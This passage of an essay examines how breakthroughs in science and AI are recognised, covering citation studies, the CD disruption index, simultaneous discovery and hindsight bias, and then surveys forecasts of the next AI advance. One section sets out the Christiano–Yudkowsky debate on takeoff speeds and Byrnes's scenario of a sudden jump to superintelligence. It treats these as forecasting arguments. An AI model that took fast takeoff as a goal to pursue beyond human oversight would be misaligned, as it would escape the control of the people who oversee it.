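| Subject | Published | Citations took off | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How substances in a solution stick to surfaces (Freundlich) | 1906 | 2002 | 11,600 |
| How to make graphite oxide (Hummers and Offeman) | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 |
| Fitting lines and planes to sets of points (Pearson) | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 |
| Confidence intervals for a proportion (Wilson) | 1927 | 1999 | 2,736 |
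| Whether quantum mechanics is complete (Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen) | 1935 | 1994 | 2,258 |

There is no gap between the scores of sleeping beauties and those of ordinary papers. Late recognition is fairly common, but the vast majority of papers have low scores and peak early. The team estimates that nearly 90% have already had their best year and then declined sharply. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) summarises an earlier study of rarely cited papers, which found that the chance of a revival fell rapidly as the period of neglect grew longer.

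Some delayed recognition is luck. *A mathematical theory of citing* shows that a few sleeping beauties would appear even if scientists copied many of their references at random. But luck probably can't explain the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues reshuffled the citations among physics papers, no paper had a delayed-recognition score (B) above 30. With its actual citations, one physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722.

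The extreme cases usually involve a second field. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of conflict in a small group, for example, went almost unnoticed for about 30 years. It became a standard example after Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used its data to test a method for finding communities in networks. The research that would use the study did not exist when it was published, so earlier readers had not necessarily misjudged it. This resembles Levinthal's account of technology, in which the decisive event is the move to a new use.

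A late rise in citations can also be misleading. Statisticians had used principal component analysis, the method in Pearson's paper, for decades before 2002, mostly without citing him. The study leaves out papers with no citations at all, and no study of this kind can count important work that nobody has recognised yet.

### Is novel work recognised more slowly?

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. About 11% of papers are novel by this standard, according to the NBER publication of the same title.

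Novel papers are riskier. The researchers report in Social Science Space that citations to highly novel papers vary 15% more than citations to other papers. Highly novel papers also have 40% higher odds than comparable papers of being among the most-cited 1% in their field and year. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance, so novelty alone is a poor guide to which papers will matter.

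Novel work also takes longer to be recognised. LSE's *Bias against novelty in science* (2016) reports that moderately novel papers were significantly more likely than others to be among the most cited, but only after at least nine years. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with an impact factor (the average number of citations per article) 18% lower. Some of the delay comes before publication. Information Matters' *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process* (2022) describes a study of about 700,000 papers in which more novel ones took longer to go from submission to acceptance. The study included only papers that were eventually accepted, so it can't show how many novel papers journals rejected for good.

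By these standards, computer scientists recognised AlexNet and ReAct quickly, partly because others could easily test both. But ReAct is only four years old, and a four-year citation count would be misleading for moderately novel papers in general. The measure of novelty also captures only one kind. The Transformer paper drew mostly on research in machine learning and translation, so it might not count as novel at all, although a reviewer in 2017 found its approach strikingly different.

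### Is science becoming less disruptive?

Another way to look for breakthroughs is to see whether a paper replaces the work before it. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, applied this idea to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the CD index, which sorts later papers into three groups:

- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
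- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that within five years six papers cite a new paper but none of its references, two cite it along with its references, and four cite only its references. Its score is (6 − 2) / 12, or 0.33. A score near 1 suggests that people no longer need the work the paper cites, while a low score suggests that the paper builds on that earlier work or has little influence.

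Park and colleagues found that the average disruption score had fallen for decades. Taken at face value, this suggests that science now depends more on incremental work and less on conceptual breakthroughs.

Much of the decline may come from errors in the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a fault in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with this score from the graphs of score distributions, although they still counted towards the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

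The team then checked the original documents for random samples of items with a disruption score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did list references. Such errors became less common as record-keeping improved, so the average score would have fallen even if research had remained just as disruptive. The team also shuffled the citations at random while keeping each paper's number of references, and the shuffled data showed nearly the same decline.

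Park and colleagues responded to an earlier version of the critique by pointing to their own checks on the result. Holst and colleagues argue that those checks fail too, because they do not allow for the jump in the index when a paper has no references. Some of the decline in the index remains for patents, so the dispute isn't settled. But the original averages are weak evidence that large conceptual steps have become rarer.

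An average can also fall while the number of breakthroughs rises. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has increased since 1980, especially in information technology. If 10 of 100 patents are disruptive in one year and 50 of 1,000 in a later year, the share has halved but the number has grown fivefold.

### Simultaneous discovery

If several people make the same discovery independently, none of them was essential to it. The sociologist Robert Merton thought discoveries were normally made this way. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963), he argues that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are working on the problem.

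Merton went further and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiple, so single discoveries are the ones that need explaining, as University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other scientists later made independently. Merton also thought that scientists' anxiety about priority showed that they expected a rival to make the same discovery soon. The historian John Hedley Brooke illustrates this with Charles Darwin, whom Alfred Russel Wallace almost beat to the theory of natural selection.

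The argument is hard to refute, because Merton could describe any discovery with a single discoverer as one where the others stopped once they heard the news. Nor do many simultaneous discoveries prove that discoveries are inevitable. Suppose many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery within some period, and on average one of them succeeds. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution:

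| Number of discoverers | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two or more | 26% |

Researchers would have missed more than a third of the possible discoveries in that period. But about 42% of the discoveries they did make would have more than one discoverer, so a historian might still conclude that discoveries are practically bound to happen.

Simultaneous discovery suggests that an idea did not depend on any one person or team. Without ReAct, for instance, someone else would probably have published a similar method fairly soon, although the groups working on such loops were less independent of one another than Darwin and Wallace were.

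We can learn little about an idea's importance from the fact that several people reached it or came close. Natural selection changed biology profoundly although two people thought of it, and at least one other investigator had seen the glowing screen that led Wilhelm Röntgen to X-rays. A step can be easy for anyone with the right equipment and still have an enormous effect.

### Knowing how things turned out

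People who know that a step worked find it difficult to judge whether it was obvious. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in experiments described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, reprinted in 2003). In one experiment, 100 students read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been, given the facts in the passage. One group of 20 was not told the result. The other four groups each read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one.

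| Outcome | Estimate by students told nothing | Estimate by students told that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The British had won, but the false reports had much the same effect as the true one. Fischhoff repeated the test with other groups and other events, making 24 comparisons in all. The estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

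The outcome students were told also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students told of a British victory rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 among those told no outcome and 4.1 among those told of a Gurkha victory.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, he asked them to guess what other students who did not know the outcome had answered, and they overestimated by 8.7 points. People therefore have trouble ignoring an outcome they know, even when they try, and tend to assume that others could have foreseen it.

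Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants and a moderately large effect, and two failures. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, though a combined analysis gave a small effect. The two failures may not be independent, since their summaries contain almost the same sentence.

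The general finding has much broader support. *Hindsight Bias* (2012) counts more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject, covering topics such as medical diagnoses and labour disputes. In a related experiment closer to the history of science, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that people who learn the result of a scientific study tend to think they could have predicted it. A replication with 608 people got a similar result, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

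These results are a reason to distrust the claim that the agent loop was obvious. Earlier work that resembles coding agents, such as wartime research on feedback, is a real precursor, but people naturally pick it out because they know that coding agents succeeded. If models had never become reliable enough for agents to work, the same people might describe AutoGPT as a fad and ReAct as a method for answering trivia questions, and would have no reason to mention feedback.

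Fischhoff's first experiment gives a rough estimate of the size of the distortion. On average, being told an outcome about doubled the odds people gave it. If someone now says that useful coding agents had an even chance in early 2023, halving the odds to correct for hindsight gives a probability of one in three. This is only an illustration, because hindsight may affect expert opinion about a technology differently from students' guesses about a war. The effect was larger for less likely outcomes, so hindsight may be most misleading about the advances that surprised people most.

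We can also learn from hindsight. We now know from the success of agents that the obstacles remaining in 2023 were easier to overcome than many people feared, but it is a mistake to assume that people could have known this at the time. Consulting statements from the time helps avoid this mistake, although someone who looks only for correct predictions will nearly always find a few. Slovic and Fischhoff found that making people consider how a study could have turned out differently is also a partial remedy.

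### Prizes and unpublished work

Prizes are a poor guide to when scientists recognised an idea. AlexNet was published in 2012, and by 2014 nearly all the teams in the ImageNet contest were using deep convolutional networks like it. The conference that published the paper didn't give it the Test of Time award until 2022, mostly because it reserves the award for papers about ten years old. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the paper, shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

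Stories of early rejection are a biased sample. Because neural networks later succeeded, people remember that a vision conference once rejected LeCun's paper. To know whether reviewers are especially bad at judging important work, we would also need to count the rejected papers that led nowhere, which few people remember.

Citations reveal little about work that nobody publishes. The Swedish apothecary Carl Wilhelm Scheele prepared fairly pure oxygen before Priestley, but Kuhn leaves him out because Scheele published only after others had announced the discovery. OpenAI likewise did not publish its training method for o1 in detail. Researchers who want to cite a detailed account of how to train a reasoning model can cite DeepSeek's, which appeared four months after o1-preview, so a historian relying on citations could easily date the advance too late and credit the wrong company. Outsiders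 also can't count how often companies independently discover the same improvement. AutoGPT and Ralph were public, but they spread as code and blog posts, which citation databases mostly leave out.

Secrecy can also distort the scores of published papers. If a company publishes a method based on its own secret research, neither its paper nor later ones can cite that research. The CD index may then rate the method as a sharp break with the past when it was one more step in a long series.

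## What form the next jump may take

Forecasters disagree about what form the next large advance in AI will take. Some expect steady gains from the methods companies already use. Others expect a different kind of AI, which might take decades to discover and then develop within months. This disagreement stems from an argument, older than ChatGPT, about whether weaker AI would change the world before very capable AI arrived.

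### Would a weaker version come first?

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that slightly less capable AI would come before extremely capable AI. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build it first. He also argues that if extremely capable AI would transform the world, slightly less capable AI would transform it almost as much.

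In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains how Christiano turned this into a forecast about the world economy, which doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That means growth averaging about 19% a year for four years before any year of 100% growth.

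Continuous progress can still be very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's estimate that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, answered Christiano's essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that a precursor nearly always exists but denies that it has to matter much. The first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but that was of no use to anyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to existing methods but broke the trend in how well computers played the game. Yudkowsky also asks which earlier cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

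Yudkowsky's main example is the chimpanzee, which he estimates has at least 95% of the human brain's design but less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make each AI system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky replies that a small change to a brain still produced a huge increase in the range of things it could learn, so such changes must be possible.

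Older technologies give some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. AI Impacts found few jumps in the overall performance of products, which supports Christiano, while the record for crossing the Atlantic supports Yudkowsky. The answer for AI may therefore depend on whether the work that matters has a threshold like the width of an ocean. Most of the work people give to agents has no such threshold, but open problems in mathematics come closer to having one.

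Christiano's economic forecast remains untested because neither kind of doubling has happened. Many people hold positions between the two. For instance, one reader commenting on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* expects better software to improve AI about 100-fold over six to twelve months before it needs new hardware. In the most extreme stories, AI improves more than 10,000-fold within days.

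### A kind of AI that needs little computing power

Steven Byrnes thinks language models will never reach general intelligence, and that a different kind of AI will reach it suddenly and with little computing power. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) bases this argument on the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, repeats roughly the same structure about 100 million times, and a fairly small genome holds the instructions for building the whole brain. Yet people with this brain learned to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which evolution prepared them for. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple learning method that nobody has found yet.

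On this view, language models get most of their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but leaves no clear way to go far beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled person and very little more to go far past it.

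| | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Hardware needed to train a system as capable as a person | About one graphics card of the kind used for games |
| Research between the first impressive results and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time this takes | 0 to 2 years |
| When such AI arrives | Probably in 5 to 25 years |

According to Byrnes, *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which language models keep improving, puts the research over the same period at millions of person-years. His own figure is so low partly because a new method gets little attention until it can do something that language models can't, and he thinks most of the hard work comes before then.

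Byrnes answers the objection that somebody would already have found such a method. He says that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that in 2025 nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a $1 million prize. He thought the proof might turn out to be simple. Claude has since helped to find one, and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the shortest computer-checkable version has 76,000 lines. Such versions are much longer than the ideas behind them, so the key step could still be simple. But the hypothesis is no longer an example of a problem that language models can't help solve.

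The objection is also stronger for this method than for most. If it needs only one graphics card, thousands of researchers have had the hardware to test it for years. They could try far more variations than people could with the Transformer, whose advantage becomes large only in expensive models. Byrnes bases his hardware estimate on his opinions about which calculations the brain performs, and nobody can check those until someone understands the cortex.

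He finds some support in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that people who take up a new machine learning method soon get close to the limit of its efficiency. If so, a new kind of AI would not need years of refinement. He estimates that learning methods have improved only about tenfold since the Transformer, which fits this view, though he calls such analogies weak evidence. In image recognition, by contrast, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that for about a decade after AlexNet, better algorithms kept halving the compute needed.

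Byrnes also offers a test of his claim about language models. People can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue, and he doesn't expect language models to ever do this alone. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, tried a much smaller version, described in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He told Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month.

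The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan. This covers the business plan in Byrnes's test but not the harder part, which is running the company for years.

### How long until the next large idea?

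In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that language models are not enough and asks how long the missing idea should take to find. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

Suppose an idea has been the latest of its size for t years. If today is a random moment in the period between that idea and the next one, then

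P(waiting more than s further years) = t / (t + s)

If the last breakthrough came t years ago, the wait for an equally important one will exceed s more years only if today falls within the first t / (t + s) of the period between them. If today is a random moment in that period, the probability of this is t / (t + s). The Transformer is nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than nine further years is 9/18, or 50%. The chance of waiting more than three is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that an equally important idea will arrive within three years. For an idea as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, and there is a 25% chance of waiting less than about five.

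Alexander concludes that someone who thinks AI needs a new paradigm should still give that paradigm a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years. This applies to two well-known sceptics, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus. By Alexander's account, LeCun thinks the first generally intelligent systems may use deep learning but won't be language models, while Marcus thinks they will combine insights from deep learning with something else. LeCun is therefore waiting for a step about as large as the Transformer, and Marcus perhaps for one as large as deep learning.

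Most of the answer depends on which past step one chooses for comparison.

| Last step of the same size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance of waiting over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 75% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 44% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 5 years | 14 years | 41% |
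| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 31% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 9% |

The rule's estimates depend heavily on the size of the missing idea, which LeCun, Marcus and their critics disagree about, and very little on whether deep learning began in 2010 or with AlexNet in 2012. The rule also allows for a long wait, which is a problem for anyone who uses it only to argue that a new paradigm could come soon. Even for an idea the size of the Transformer, the last column gives almost a one-in-three chance of waiting more than twenty years.

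A different reference class gives lower chances. It assumes that large ideas arrive at random but at a constant average rate. Alexander's list has two of roughly the right size, deep learning and the Transformer, in the 59 years since the multi-layer perceptron. At that rate, the chance of another within three years is about 10%. Counting only the years since 2010 gives one in 16 years, and a chance of 17%. Alexander would object that a constant rate is too pessimistic, because there are far more AI researchers than before and AI is starting to help them. He admits that the easiest ideas may be gone, but thinks the growth in researchers usually makes up for that.

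The next breakthrough may also go unrecognised at first. Even people at Google initially underrated the Transformer, so a list of breakthroughs made in 2018 might have left it out. An idea on that scale may already be in print without anyone having noticed its importance, in which case the nine-year wait is over.

Even so, a new idea might take years to have an effect. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander thinks that companies spent most of that time building larger models and that they could now give a promising idea enormous amounts of compute right away. Giving the agent loop that much compute would not have been enough, because it had to wait for better models.

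Alexander also doubts that progress would be interrupted for long if the sceptics are right that an idea is missing. Companies have little reason to gamble on new paradigms while larger language models keep getting better. If the models stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the alternatives they already knew about, and then progress would resume. This assumes that one of those alternatives works. Neural networks spent years out of fashion because they didn't work well enough with the data and computers of the time.

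### New data instead of new ideas

All of these forecasts assume that progress depends on ideas. The AI researcher Jack Morris disagrees in *There are no new ideas in AI*, a 2025 essay that Freethink reprinted. He names four breakthroughs and argues that each gave researchers a new source of data. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, Transformers from web text, chatbots from people's ratings of their answers, and reasoning models from programs that check answers. The methods were mostly old, and the kind of reinforcement learning behind the last two goes back to 1992.

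Morris thinks other designs could have taken the place of AlexNet or the Transformer. As evidence, he cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a different kind of network, until it did about as well as a Transformer trained on the same data. He takes this as a hint that the training data limits how much any design can learn.

The history only partly supports this. AlexNet's rivals had the same images and made no progress. The web was full of text long before 2017, and programmers had used compilers to check code for decades before o1. In each case the data were available, but researchers needed a method that could use them. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and Transformers showed that design also matters when the data stay the same. The state-space model shows that a second design can catch up once people know what is possible, which is easier than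 getting there first.

Morris suggests that the next breakthrough may come from video or robots. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and it contains information about movement and physics that text leaves out. He thinks robots could also gather useful data once computers can handle the output of their cameras and sensors.

Recent results suggest that language models may become useful in robotics before anyone has such data on a large scale. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November 2026, compared with 27.6% for the previous version, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It beat most systems built to control robots. Controlling a real robot is harder, and Anthropic may have used more relevant training data than before, but the improvement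 looks more like an existing technology moving into a new domain, as Levinthal describes, than a breakthrough in data.

Morris left agents off his list, and in the same essay he wrote that anyone who thought an agent could work for an hour without help was fooling themselves. But companies now train models on agents' own attempts at tasks, so the agent loop is a better example of his argument than he could have known in 2025.

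### Simple ideas that people missed

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects that there are still important ideas to find. In his November 2026 essay on perplexity, he observes that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that researchers missed for years. He writes that AI could conceivably produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

He bases this on what happened in mathematics. As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave one internal model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It produced 722 manuscripts, including solutions to 90 of the 500 on one list of the most important open problems. The average solution took about three hours of computing. The model evidently failed on most of the 4,000 problems, but its successes came almost all at once, after a single upgrade.

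The comparison depends on whether the model produced new ideas or only applied known methods with great persistence. The best-documented case is the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns a system of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns. According to the conjecture, even when some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, which roughly means no fast method is likely to exist.

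Earlier attempts to prove it used two standard codes and got stuck. A code here is a way of writing down information so that a few random checks can detect errors. The model invented a third code. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem since about 2009, considers this code the innovation in the proof, according to the abstract of her talk in Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026). She calls it "Hadamard with a noise test", after one of the two older codes. It was a conceptual step and also a new combination, which is what Arthur thinks all inventions are.

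An earlier example came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a belief about distances between points that dated back to Paul Erdős in 1946. In *The Month AI Conquered Math*, Alberto quotes mathematicians who took the result as proof that AI can have original and ingenious ideas.

Models have done worse when the goal was less exact. In November, Hong tested six models on research tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and they mostly reused existing ideas. Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. Mathematicians chose the problems that OpenAI's model solved. Defector argues that good conjectures come from struggling with older ones and developing a sense of what is promising, which mathematicians call taste. The results so far show that AI can find a new idea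 when someone has stated exactly what the idea must achieve.

Pretraining research is closer to mathematics in this respect than most of Epoch AI's tasks are, because a lower loss is an exact goal that a computer can measure. However, a proof checker can verify a long proof with fairly little compute, while testing a new training method requires a training run, which takes much more. The results of a small run may not predict those of a large one well.

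Anyone with access to GPT-3 could have tested chain of thought in an afternoon. The Chinchilla correction to scaling laws was just as simple to state, but finding it took far more compute. AI could probably find ideas like chain of thought very quickly. For ideas like the Chinchilla correction, it could suggest thousands of candidates but would still have to wait for the compute to test them. A rapid series of breakthroughs in 2027 is therefore most plausible for improvements that show up in small training runs.

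Pachocki may also be wrong about how much there is to find. If Byrnes is right that researchers soon get close to the limit of a method, few simple improvements to the Transformer remain, however clever the system looking for them. OpenAI's steep fall in perplexity in 2026 suggests there was still room for improvement, although some of the fall came from more compute. The automated search has probably already begun. Latent Space reported in September that Pachocki considered GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had been waiting for.

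### Techniques that could follow the agent loop

The next jump might also come the way the agent loop did. Programmers already knew the idea and had tried it, but it mostly failed until better models arrived. Several current techniques could follow the same course.

Teams of agents are the furthest along. Hindustan Times reports that Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to write a prototype operating system, which starts up on a laptop and has its own windows, drivers and installer. Large teams are very sensitive to reliability for the same reason long tasks are. If a project has 1,000 independent parts and each is 99% likely to be sound, the chance that every part is sound is less than 1 in 20,000, but at 99.9% each it rises to 37%.

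Building an operating system suits a team of agents because programs can test many of the system's parts separately. A more important sign would be a team doing much better than a single agent with the same budget on work that is hard to divide or check, such as choosing a research direction.

Long-term memory is less developed. Agents keep notes in files, as Ralph and Osmani's loops do, but an agent has to decide what to write down and later find the right note without filling its history with irrelevant ones. Of the candidates, long-term memory is most like the original loop because it needs no new training and depends on the model's judgment. If it starts to work, an agent using the same model throughout should complete similar tasks faster and with fewer mistakes in its third month on a project than in its first.

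Continual learning would go further by changing the model's parameters as it works, so it could learn skills that are hard to put into notes. Byrnes expects this to be a central feature of the next kind of AI. Today's models can already learn within a single session. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring unfamiliar environments. But what the model learns stays in its history and disappears when the session ends. To show that continual learning works, developers would need a model that gets better at a job over weeks without getting worse at anything else, and that beats a fresh copy given all its notes.

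The easiest way to notice such a change early is to retry a failed technique, unchanged, with every new model. StackBlitz did roughly this with Bolt.new. If the success rate rises with each model, the technique probably needs better models, as the agent loop did. If it stays flat while the models improve at everything else, the problem is more likely to be the technique itself.

A new design needs a different kind of test, since its advantage may be small at first. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, comparing tiny models of several sizes was enough to show the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM. A lead that grows with model size, if other groups reproduced it, would be a better early sign than a benchmark record. For Pachocki's avalanche, the sign would be perplexity falling much faster than the growth in compute can explain. He expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's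 log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

Byrnes's forecast implies the fewest early signs. The systems he describes would go from looking unimpressive to overtaking people in two years or less, and he thinks their developers might not release them as products before then.
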